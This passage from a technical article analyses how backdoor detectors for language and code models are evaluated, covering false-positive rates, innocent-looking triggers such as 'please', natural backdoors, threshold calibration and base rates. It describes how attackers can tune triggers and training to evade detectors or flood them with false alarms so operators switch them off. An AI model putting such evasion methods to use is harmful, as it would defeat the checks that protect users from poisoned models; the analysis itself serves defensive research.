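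The disadvantage is that the clean side contains only one kind of input. A false-positive rate on Devign covers only C functions from QEMU and FFmpeg. Both projects appear in the training, validation and test sets, so a team that sets a threshold on the validation set is tuning it on code much like the test code. A company's own code could be very different. It may include machine-generated functions with hundreds of similar lines, old code with one-letter names, or identifiers in Portuguese. A perplexity detector could rate any of these as improbable, or a monitor such as LCF could flag it as abnormal.

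A better test would include at least one set of clean code from projects not used to train the model or choose the threshold, and would report the false-positive rate on that code separately. If a detector flags 5% of QEMU functions and 30% of functions from an unfamiliar project, averaging the two would hide the 30% rate, which is the one a new customer most needs to know.

Some clean inputs contain the trigger by chance. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often backdoors in three models responded to 5,000 ordinary requests:

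| Words in the trigger | Ordinary requests that activated the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% |

A one-word trigger therefore affected 40 to 60 innocent requests out of 5,000, and a two-word trigger affected 10 to 15. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they measure the backdoor's mistakes rather than a detector's. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* reports a measure with a clearer name, the false trigger rate, alongside the attack success rate.

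A model can also produce a backdoor's target output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. One of the LLaDA-8B backdoors in UNMASK's tests was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The model answered 18% of them without the trigger, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's own tendency to comply.

### An innocent "please"

Wang and colleagues expected attackers to try ordinary words as triggers, because UNMASK gives a low score to words that fit their context. They retrained the code-inserting backdoor on LLaDA-8B with three such words, each placed at the front of the prompt:

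| Trigger | Clean coding instructions that contain it | Attack success rate | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.1% | 89% | 0.998 | 100% |
| given | 23% | 92% | 1.000 | 100% |
| function | 15% | 87% | 0.994 | 100% |

The frequencies come from the clean instructions in the training data. Without the added word, the models produced the malicious code on none of the 100 clean prompts.

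That last result is surprising for "given". If the test prompts resembled the training data, and if the researchers deleted only the word they had added, about 23 of the clean prompts still contained "given". None of them activated the backdoor, so the model must have learned something more specific than the word, perhaps its position or its poor fit with the text around it. The added "given" sits in front of a finished request, as in "given Write a function", unlike the ordinary use in "Given a list of numbers, write a function". UNMASK's independence score also measures poor fit, which could explain the near-perfect detection.

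"Please" is different because it fits naturally in a prompt, as in a polite user's "Please write a function." At a frequency of 0.1%, the expected number of clean test prompts containing "please" was 0.1, so the test almost certainly included none. The 5% false-positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often clean prompts containing "please" are flagged, which is the case that matters most for this trigger.

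If a user begins a request with "please", and an attacker adds "please" to the front of the same request, the two prompts are identical. UNMASK uses only the prompt and the model, so it must classify both the same way. Since it caught every triggered prompt in the test, it would presumably flag nearly every request that a user begins with "please".

Whether those alarms are false depends on what makes an input triggered:

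| Situation | Somebody tampered with the request | The request contains the trigger | The model gives the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker adds "please" and the attack works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker adds "please" and the attack fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user writes "please" and gets malicious code | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user writes "please" and gets a normal answer | No | Yes | No |

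A clean input is normally one that nobody has tampered with, so by that definition both alarms on the polite user are false. But if the model is about to return malicious code, blocking the answer is right. The alarm would be a mistake only if the operator took it as evidence against the user and, for example, suspended the account. If the model would have answered normally, the alarm doesn't help with that request, although it may still lead a security team to the backdoor.

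The definition of a triggered input can greatly change the reported false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of a service's requests begin with "please", and UNMASK flags all of these and 5% of the rest. If only tampered inputs count as triggered, the false-positive rate is 9.75%, nearly double the figure from the test. If any input that leads the model to produce malicious code counts, most of the additional alarms are correct, because 89% of the polite requests would have produced such code. The false-positive rate among the remaining requests is then 5.5%.

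A backdoor that active would return malicious code for more than 4% of all requests, and users' complaints would soon expose it. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer rarer words or combinations of words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses triggers of two or three words to avoid accidental activations. Ordinary users rarely type such triggers, which also makes the counting problem smaller.

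The most useful test would add a third group of inputs, untampered requests that happen to contain the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor know the trigger, so they can easily write a few hundred of these. They could then report how many the detector flags, and how many of those flagged requests would have led the model to produce the target output.

### Patterns that mislead models nobody poisoned

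Natural backdoors create the same difficulty without any attacker. Chen and colleagues searched normally trained models for variable or function names that would push as many inputs as possible towards a chosen label. The most effective names made CodeBERT label 57% of defective functions "safe", compared with 74% for UniXcoder and 10% for CodeT5. In summarisation and repair, the rates were mostly below 10%. One name found using an imitation of GPT-3.5 made the real GPT-3.5 describe "open" operations as "close" 12% of the time, while two others had no effect.

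Some of these trigger names are too strange to turn up by accident. In one example, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made a model label a defective function "safe". But in a code-search example, the trigger was `filename`, which appears in 3.7% of the Python samples in CodeSearchNet. Renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth place to second in the results for "Read credentials from file".

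Every trigger that Chen and colleagues checked for code search and summarisation in CodeBERT included at least one word that was unusually common alongside the target, as expected from dataset bias. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing another word. But the biased words did little on their own, so a defender couldn't just list them and flag every function that contains one.

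Chen and colleagues then tried five existing types of defence. Activation clustering and KillBadCode screen the training data, DeCE changes the training procedure, CodePurify checks and rewrites inputs, and unlearning retrains the model to ignore triggers that a search has already found. The table gives the average share of functions whose label the natural triggers changed in defect detection:

| Model | No defence | Activation clustering | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | Unlearning |
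|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.7% | 23.6% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| CodeT5 | 6.4% | 11.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| UniXcoder | 68.1% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 29.1% | 1.2% |

CodePurify, the only input detector of the five, more than halved the rate for CodeBERT and UniXcoder. It was less consistent elsewhere. In summarisation, it cut the rate for CodeT5 from 16.0% to 8.4%, but the rate for UniXcoder rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

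CodePurify's 15% for CodeBERT isn't comparable with the 44% that Mu and colleagues measured against planted backdoors, because Chen and colleagues, unlike Mu and colleagues, counted only changed labels.

Unlearning needs to know the triggers beforehand. It has an advantage in this test because Chen and colleagues evaluated it on triggers from the same kind of search that supplies them. They acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before unlearning.

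CodePurify lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.2 to 2.4 points in defect detection. Its results do not include a false-positive rate, which is hard to define for natural backdoors.

Replacing a flagged variable's name with a neutral one and rerunning the model would separate useful alarms from false ones. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a function does, so it shouldn't change whether the function has a defect. If the model's label changes anyway, the model has a real weakness, whoever chose the original name; otherwise the alarm was false. This check doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it works only for names, not whole statements.

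In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved the activations by an average distance of 7.8, and a natural one moved them by 2.8. A detector with a threshold set to catch the planted trigger could easily miss the natural one.

### How strongly the attacker trained the backdoor

Researchers normally plant backdoors with standard training settings, which make the attack reliable and the experiment quick. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether detection depends on those settings. This team, which is not the one behind CodeScan, studied scanners that judge whole models rather than inputs.

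Three scanners were first tested on 140 text classifiers from TrojAI, a competition in which half the models had backdoors. They caught 69–81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0–17% of the clean ones. A second test used new backdoors planted in classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, with three kinds of trigger and three strengths of training. Both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect than the standard strength did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, one scanner's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

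A scanner that searches for the trigger can still reach it after light training, but the trigger's effect looks too weak to be a backdoor. After heavy training, the model responds to the exact trigger and to almost nothing similar, so close guesses don't guide the search toward it. The third scanner compares statistics of the model's weights with those of example models, and heavy training moves the weights far outside the range of those examples.

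Yan and colleagues didn't test code models or input detectors, but ConfGuard shows a similar dependence. On CommonsenseQA, it caught few attacks at the lowest poisoning rates and nearly all of them once the rate reached about 15%. As the poisoning rate increased, the false-positive rate first rose and then fell. ConfGuard's developers suggest that a little poisoning makes the model less confident on its normal task, that more poisoning lets it learn both tasks confidently, and that heavy poisoning leaves too few clean samples to learn from.

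If that explanation is right, the false-positive rate depends partly on the attacker. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker trained the model then can't be sure that the detection and false-positive rates measured at one poisoning rate apply. Researchers could test at several poisoning rates and report the lowest detection rate alongside the average.

### Models without a backdoor

Most models that people download probably have no planted backdoor. On those models, any warning from a detector is a false alarm unless it flags a natural backdoor. But the main tests of OSeqL and ConfGuard measured false-positive rates only on backdoored models. Wang and colleagues also ran UNMASK on unpoisoned models, where its false-positive rates were between 5% and 8%.

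Testing a single clean model isn't enough, because clean models differ too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor in the changes that further training makes to a model's weights. Its threshold was the highest score in a comparison group of clean models that had all gone through the same training procedure. The scanner flagged two of six other clean models. Both had learned at a quarter of the usual speed, and their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold.

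After the researchers adjusted each model's weight changes for their overall size, the scanner no longer flagged any of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. Six is a small sample, but the original false-positive rate had not shown the problem at all because it was measured on models trained in only one way.

An unpoisoned model is also the right control for the attack success rate, because it shows how often triggered inputs produce the target output without a planted backdoor, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

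### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can change the backdoor to avoid it. For example, phrase triggers lowered UNMASK's detection rate to as low as 61% at a 5% false-positive rate.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on how the attacker stores the backdoor. The backdoors in their main tests are stored in small add-ons to the original model, which take little compute to train. When they changed all of LLaDA-8B's weights instead, the detection rate stayed at 100% for inserted code but fell from 99% to 87% for a backdoor that altered particular attributes of the answer.

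The result for a backdoor trained to hide its early effect on the model's predictions is harder to express as a detection rate. Its attack success rate fell to 6%, so 100 triggered prompts would contain about six successful attacks. Under OSeqL's or ConfGuard's counting rule, the detection rate would be calculated from only those six prompts, and one miss would lower it by 17 percentage points. If every triggered prompt counted, the detection rate might be very low even though about 94 of the 100 prompts would have done no harm. Reporting the attack success rate under defence avoids both problems.

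None of these experiments measured whether an attacker could raise the false-positive rate. Judging by the calculation for "please", a trigger that many users type innocently would raise it. An operator who sees the share of flagged requests double may then loosen the threshold or switch the detector off.

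## Setting a threshold from clean prompts

A defender who has never seen the trigger can't test a threshold on attacks, so the usual solution is to run the detector on prompts known to be clean and set the threshold near the top of their scores. If 5% of these prompts score above the threshold, about 5% of future clean prompts should too. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of prompts tested and on whether future prompts resemble them.

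### Fifty clean scores

The procedure is short:

1. Score N clean prompts, called the calibration prompts.
2. Sort the scores and use the k-th highest as the threshold.
3. Flag any new prompt that scores higher.

If a new clean prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, and no two scores tie, then:

probability of a false alarm = k / (N + 1)

To see why, add the new prompt to the N calibration prompts. Nothing sets it apart from the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. The detector flags it only if it ranks among the top k. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works or how its scores are distributed. Ties can only lower the rate, because the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

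A defender with 50 clean prompts and a 5% target false-positive rate cannot put exactly 5% of the scores above the threshold, because that would be 2.5 scores. Setting the threshold at the second-highest score gives an average false-positive rate of 2/51, or 3.9%.

That is an average over all the sets of 50 prompts the defender might have drawn, and the one set they do draw may give a higher rate. The true rate will exceed 9% if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from the top-scoring 9% of all clean prompts. The chance of none is 0.91⁵⁰, or 0.9%, and the chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.09 × 0.91⁴⁹, or 4.4%. About one defender in twenty would therefore have a true rate above 9%.

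| Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Rate that one defender in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 50 scores | 2.0% | 8% | 5.8% |
| Second highest | 3.9% | 28% | 9.1% |
| Third highest | 5.9% | 54% | 12.1% |

Using more clean prompts to set the threshold makes the false-alarm rate more predictable. If defenders each use 1,000 prompts and set the threshold at the 50th highest score, their true false-alarm rates average 5.0%, and only one defender in twenty has a rate above about 6.2%.

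### UNMASK on unpoisoned models

Wang and colleagues set UNMASK's threshold using 50 clean prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Because 5% of 50 is 2.5, they round up to 3 and use the third-highest score as the threshold, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

On an unpoisoned LLaDA-8B, the false-positive rate was 7.2% for prompts from the code-insertion test, 6.5% for those from the safety-bypass test, 5.8% for inserted content and 5.2% for altered attributes. On four unpoisoned models given prompts from the rare-word attack, it ranged from 5.5% to 7.6%. All eight rates are above the 5% goal, but their average, 6.3%, is close to 5.9%.

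These results are weaker evidence than they appear. A single test on 50 prompts could give 6% or 8% but not 7.2%, so the figures must be averages over several tests. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues randomly split the same 100 clean prompts 30 times, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. If they did the same here, the ranking argument applies exactly, and the average false alarm rate over all possible splits is 5.9% even for a detector that scores prompts at random. Averages over 30 splits would typically differ from 5.9% by a little under one percentage point, which is enough to explain most of the variation in the results.

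The tests therefore confirm that the calibration procedure works, but they don't show how often UNMASK would flag clean prompts from another source.

The same arithmetic limits UNMASK's accuracy on a balanced test set. A detector that caught every triggered prompt but flagged 5.9% of clean ones would be 97.1% accurate. UNMASK reached 97% in eight of the twelve groups of results, so nearly all its errors there were false alarms caused by using the third-highest score as the threshold.

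UNMASK calculates its headline detection rate of 99.3% differently. It sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate using the same 100 clean prompts on which it reports the result, whereas a defender has to set the threshold before the prompts arrive.

Calibrating a threshold on clean prompts can control a detector's false-positive rate, but the detector may still catch very few triggered prompts if its scores don't separate them from clean ones. Wang and colleagues replaced ConfGuard's usual fixed cutoff of ten confident tokens with a calibrated one because diffusion models can produce that many on clean prompts. At a 5% false-positive rate, ConfGuard caught at most 7% of the triggered prompts in eight of the twelve groups. ConfGuard was designed for left-to-right models, so these results aren't a fair test of how well it works on them.

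### No false alarms in 100 prompts

A false-positive rate measured on test prompts has sampling error. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of no false alarms in 100 clean prompts would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no false alarms in 100 prompts therefore rules out only rates above about 3%. For n prompts, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

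Five false alarms in 100 clean prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%. OSeqL raised 266 false alarms on 448 functions, which is consistent with a rate from about 55% to 64%. That estimate is precise enough to reject OSeqL as an automatic filter.

These ranges are valid only if the prompts are independent. A hundred functions from one project provide less information than one function from each of a hundred projects, because similar functions tend to cause the same false alarms.

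Tests on training data can be much larger. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present CodeTracer, a tool that looks for the training examples behind a malicious code completion. They tested it with 80,000 clean examples and, in most cases, 20 poisoned ones. Across eight attacks and three vulnerabilities, CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean examples, or 0.03–0.09%. A sample this large can distinguish such small rates. For example, 40 alarms in 80,000 are compatible with true rates from about 0.04% to 0.07%.

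However, CodeTracer retrieves only the 500 of the 80,000 examples that most resemble the malicious code, then asks GPT-4.1 whether each one has the same unsafe behaviour. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed 0.6%, even if GPT-4.1 answers "yes" every time. If the 500 include all 20 poisoned examples, the other 480 are clean, and 25 to 72 false alarms are about 5–15% of the clean examples that GPT-4.1 reads.

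Both ways of calculating the rate are legitimate. The rate over all 80,000 measures how much of the dataset a team would lose by deleting everything CodeTracer flags. The rate over the 480 is a better measure of how well GPT-4.1 distinguishes poisoned code from similar clean code. Some of its false alarms may be useful, since a flagged file could contain a real vulnerability that an ordinary programmer introduced by accident.

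An input detector has no such retrieval step. It judges every request, so its false-positive rate isn't comparable with CodeTracer's 0.03–0.09%.

### A margin for bad luck

A defender may want more than a good average. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, give a method that limits the chance of an unlucky threshold. The defender chooses α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With n clean inputs, the method calculates a margin:

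ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

It then sets the threshold so that a fraction 1 − α + ε of the clean inputs score below it. If α is larger than ε and future clean inputs come from the same distribution, the true false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof compares the share of clean calibration inputs below each possible score with the share of all clean inputs below it. A standard inequality shows that the largest gap between the two shares exceeds ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), which equals δ for the margin above. If the largest gap is at most ε, at least 1 − α of all clean inputs score below the threshold.

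Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean inputs by default. If α and δ are both 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the threshold is the 99.3rd percentile of the clean scores, and only about seven of the 1,000 scores are above it. With 50 inputs, the margin would be 19 points. The method then uses the highest clean score as the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies. With α and δ at 5%, the theorem requires at least 738 clean inputs.

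This is more cautious than necessary, because the inequality holds for every possible threshold at once and the defender uses only one. The counting argument from the 50-prompt example gives the same assurance with 59 prompts. If the defender sets the threshold at the highest of the 59 scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the prompts comes from the top-scoring 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 1,000 prompts, the defender could leave about 38 scores above the threshold instead of seven, and this lower threshold would catch more triggered inputs.

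The theorem also requires the calibration scores to behave like the scores of new clean inputs. That can fail if the detector is fitted to the same inputs that set its threshold, as Xian and colleagues' detector is. It measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for the clean inputs, allowing for their spread. Because the calibration inputs helped determine that average and spread, they tend to score lower than new clean inputs, and the false-positive rate can exceed its limit.

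Xian and colleagues stabilise their estimate of the spread to reduce this problem, and their measured rates on images followed the theoretical limits. A simpler precaution is to fit the detector on half of the clean inputs and set the threshold on the other half. UNMASK doesn't need this split because it uses its calibration prompts only to set the threshold.

### The best rule at a fixed false-positive rate

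A detector can stay within a limit on false alarms and still miss most attacks. For example, one that assigned scores at random could meet a 5% limit while catching only 5% of attacks. Xian and colleagues point out that the detection rate can't be guaranteed in a comparable way without assumptions about the triggered inputs.

Xian and colleagues therefore analyse a simplified case. Clean inputs are lists of numbers that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the attacker's model is a linear classifier, and the trigger adds the same list of numbers to every input. The defender knows the size of this addition but not its direction. They prove that each model that meets the attacker's goal corresponds to only one trigger of that size, so the defender can work out the trigger from the model.

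The defender then knows how both clean and triggered inputs are distributed. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the most powerful rule, meaning the one with the highest detection rate at a given false-positive rate. It flags an input if the ratio

probability as a triggered input / probability as a clean input

is high enough. For inputs on a continuous scale, these are probability densities.

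Suppose a detector computes one number per input. On clean inputs this number is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger adds 2. The likelihood ratio rises with the number, so no rule with the same false-positive rate catches more triggered inputs than flagging everything above a cutoff. A cutoff of 1.645 flags 5% of clean inputs and 64% of triggered ones. If the trigger added 4 instead, the same cutoff would catch 99% of triggered inputs.

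Defenders of real neural networks don't know either distribution, so Xian and colleagues' practical detector measures an input's distance from the clean average. This distance shows how unusual the input is but ignores the direction in which the trigger moves it. In the one-number case, the detector flags values far from zero on either side, which lowers the detection rate from 64% to 52%. The loss is much greater when inputs have more numbers. If an input had 100 independent numbers and the trigger shifted only one by 2, the distance rule would catch about 9% of triggered inputs, while the best rule would still catch 64%.

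The practical detector still worked well on images. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for ten attacks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and between 0.71 and 0.99 on traffic signs. On a text classifier for film reviews, two other detectors that use activations did better against one of the two attacks. Xian and colleagues didn't test code models, so it is safer to apply their theorem on false positives to those models than to apply their detection results.

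### Limiting missed attacks instead

*OSCS* (2026) describes a method for controlling a detector's "FAR", which here means "false acceptance rate" and concerns malicious inputs that the system lets through. In some fields, "FAR" instead means "false alarm rate", another name for the false-positive rate. The guarantee in *OSCS* therefore covers the opposite mistake from the false positives that Xian and colleagues limit.

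The term "false acceptance rate" can mean either the share of malicious inputs that the system accepts or the share of accepted inputs that are malicious. If one request in 1,000 is malicious and the system accepts everything, the first rate is 100% and the second is 0.1%. Keeping the rate below 1% would require the system to reject more than 99% of malicious inputs under the first definition, but accepting everything would already meet that limit under the second.

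OSCS takes scores from an existing detector and decides whether to accept each input as it arrives. It keeps updating an estimate of how the scores in the incoming stream are distributed, and uses this to judge how likely each input is to be benign, without needing examples of malicious inputs. Under certain conditions, it keeps the false acceptance rate within a limit set by the user, apart from an excess that shrinks towards zero. The experiments cover backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

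We can learn about attacks from unlabelled traffic by comparing it with known clean prompts. Suppose 2% of known clean prompts have scores in a certain range, while 4% of incoming prompts do. If ordinary users haven't changed, clean prompts can account for at most half of the incoming prompts in that range. The rest must be something else, presumably attacks.

This reasoning has two weak points. If only one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, the attacks barely change the score distribution and are hard to detect. A new customer's unfamiliar code can also produce the same excess of high scores as an attack.

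A limit on missed attacks also needs a separate limit on false alarms. A system that rejects every request never accepts a malicious one.

### When future prompts are different

The guarantee on false positives depends on future clean prompts resembling the calibration prompts. A change of programming language can break it even if the calibration set contains both the old and new languages. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of a company's calibration prompts concern Python and 10% concern C, and the threshold flags 2% of the Python prompts and 32% of the C prompts. The overall false-positive rate is 5%, but a customer who works only in C would have a rate of 32% with the same model and threshold. The same thing can happen with projects, coding styles or the human language of the requests.

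One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs its own clean prompts, and a company with 50 clean prompts per language gets the sampling errors in the table above for every language.

LCF, the monitor that compares activations between layers, may have had a problem of this kind. Its target false-alarm rate was 10%, but the measured rates were 12.5–15.7%, which Min and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set. But with 200 calibration examples, the true rate has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 15%, and two of the four measured rates were above 15%. A difference between the calibration and test prompts, or a flaw in how the monitor learned what was normal, is probably part of the explanation.

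Prompt length matters particularly for detectors such as UNMASK that use the highest score of any token. If token scores were independent, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean prompts with 65 tokens would flag 1.9% of those with 24 tokens, 9.6% of those with 128, and nearly all of those with 10,000.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 clean coding prompts of 24 to 128 tokens, using half of them to set the threshold. The false-positive rates for five length groups, from shortest to longest, were 2.4%, 3.9%, 7.0%, 4.2% and 5.4%. The longest prompts had about twice the rate of the shortest, but each group had only about 50 test prompts at a time, so the difference could be chance. Separate thresholds for the five groups made the rates more even, between 4.5% and 6.6%, but raised the overall rate from 4.6% to 5.7%. These results don't show what would happen on a prompt that includes several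 source files.

How a model was trained can matter too. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) compares how training changed a model's weights with how it changed a reference model's. If the scanned model changed much less than the reference model, the difference between them mostly reflects the reference model. This probably explains why the scanner flagged two clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed.

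Rescaling each model's changes to the usual size removed those two false alarms. It also reduced the score of a model trained at twice the usual speed from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. The rescaling worked because the researcher knew what had changed and could correct for it. An operator whose detector starts flagging a new customer's code may not know the cause.

Another weakness of the scanner is that its threshold for one type of model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was the score of a single clean model. By the ranking argument, another clean model trained in the same way would have a one-in-two chance of scoring higher. The scanner produced no false positives on this type of model, but that threshold offers little assurance that it would not flag the next clean model.

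Finally, some calibration prompts may contain triggers, for example if the defender collects them from live traffic. Suppose three of UNMASK's 50 prompts do, and they score higher than all the others. The threshold, set at the third-highest score, is then the lowest of those three. By the same ranking argument, a new triggered prompt has only a 75% chance of exceeding it, even though the detector separates triggered and clean prompts perfectly. The false-positive rate would also fall to almost zero, which the defender might mistake for an improvement.

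## What an alarm means when triggers are rare

A threshold set on clean prompts can keep the false-positive rate near 5%, but an operator looking at a flagged prompt wants to know the detector's precision, which is the probability that a flagged prompt contains a trigger. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all incoming prompts that contain a trigger. Prevalence was about one half in the tests of OSeqL and UNMASK, but it is probably tiny in a real service.

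### Ten triggered prompts in a million

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, ten of them triggered, and checks them with a detector that has the operating point Wang and colleagues report for UNMASK, a 99.3% detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The expected numbers of alarms are:

true alarms = 10 × 0.993 = 9.93

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.05 = 49,999.5

The precision is 9.93 / 50,009, or 0.02%. Only about one alarm in 5,000 is real.

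For any prevalence p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all prompts that are both triggered and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, where an alarm multiplies the odds of a trigger by d / f. Here that factor is about 20, which raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The alarm is good evidence, but the starting odds were very low. OSeqL's factor on CodeBERT defect detection is only 1.7, because it flags 59% of clean functions.

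The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 99.3% of triggered prompts:

| Prevalence | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.001% (ten in a million) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

Half the alarms are true when pd equals (1 − p)f. With ten triggered prompts in a million, this requires a false-positive rate of 9.93 / 999,990, or about 1 in 100,000, which is 5,000 times lower than 5%. For a detector that catches nearly every triggered prompt, the required false-positive rate roughly equals the prevalence. Better detection can't make up for a 5% false-positive rate, since catching all ten triggered prompts would add only 0.07 true alarms.

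Such a low rate is also hard to set and to verify. Setting the threshold would take about 100,000 clean prompts, by the ranking argument for calibration prompts, and confirming the rate would take about 300,000 more with no false alarms. UNMASK used 50 clean prompts to set its threshold. Its 99.3% detection rate applies only at a 5% false-positive rate, and a threshold strict enough to lower that rate to 1 in 100,000 might miss many more triggers.

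The absence of an alarm is much more informative in absolute terms. The detector passes about 950,000 prompts, of which an expected 0.07 are triggered, or about 1 in 14 million.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

People often ignore prevalence when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit its usefulness.

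The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the prevalence is 20 in a million, close to the rate in the example above. If the detector catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms are true at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are true at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

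Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. If so, the break-even rate of 1 in 100,000 is still too high for a detector whose alarms a person has to read.

The analogy with backdoor detection holds wherever a detector judges a stream of mostly harmless inputs one at a time. It also extends to the distinction between anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, and signature detectors, which look for known attacks. In Axelsson's review, every anomaly detector had a false-positive rate at least ten times higher than the office network required, while the best signature detectors came close to the required rate. A backdoor detector that doesn't know the trigger is an anomaly detector, but once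 a team has confirmed one true alarm, it can search all other prompts for the same trigger. If the trigger is a rare string such as `int capacity = 5333;`, that search will produce almost no false alarms.

The analogy with intrusion detection is weaker in two respects. Axelsson could reasonably assume a couple of attempted intrusions every day, but if a code model has no planted backdoor, the prevalence of backdoored inputs is zero. A code assistant can also automatically refuse or rewrite a flagged request, so no security officer has to read 50,000 alarms, but the false alarms then cause 50,000 users' requests to be refused or rewritten.

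Recent work on AI agents has the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that search the record of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the samples in the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

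They then tested several detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. That ratio implies a false-positive rate about a quarter of the detection rate, so at the same threshold its precision on a balanced test set would be about 80%. When they changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, precision at the 2% hijacking rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

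### How DetBadCode finds poisoned samples

Researchers can also mishandle prevalence when they calculate precision. The clearest example is a table for DetBadCode, the training-data screen by Yuan and colleagues. DetBadCode extends KillBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. Like DetBadCode, KillBadCode adds up each token's scores across the dataset, using a language model trained on about 2,000 clean snippets. It then selects the ten tokens with the highest totals and discards every sample that contains one of them.

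The last step causes the false alarms because a clean function may contain one of the ten tokens. The method also depends heavily on the clean snippets. In one test, poisoning 0.5% of them reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0.11%.

DetBadCode adds two filters. The first removes candidate tokens that aren't strongly associated with one label. An attacker who wants defective functions labelled non-defective has to put the trigger into many samples with the non-defective label, whereas most ordinary tokens are spread more evenly. The second filter keeps a sample unless it contains a suspicious token that could be removed without breaking the code or changing its meaning. For example, `rb` can be dropped from `get_credential_rb`, but the main word of a variable's name usually can't.

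One of the harder attacks for KillBadCode inserts a different randomly generated piece of dead code into each poisoned function. On defect detection, KillBadCode flagged 14.88% of clean samples under this attack. The first filter alone reduced this to 7.77%, the second alone to 12.31%, and both together to 2.04%. The detection rate stayed at 100% throughout. The filters helped less when the trigger was a renamed variable, where the false-positive rate fell from 23.43% to 14.41%.

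### A precision of 85% or 6%

For the attack with generated dead code, Yuan and colleagues report that KillBadCode has 100% recall, a 14.88% false-positive rate and 85.12% precision. They poisoned 1% of the training samples, and at that prevalence the three figures can't all be right under the standard definitions.

The Devign training set has 21,854 functions, so about 218 were poisoned and 21,636 were clean. Flagging 14.88% of the clean ones means discarding 3,219 of them along with the 218 poisoned ones, for a precision of 218 / 3,437, or about 6%. The F1 score would be about 12%, while the table gives 91.92%.

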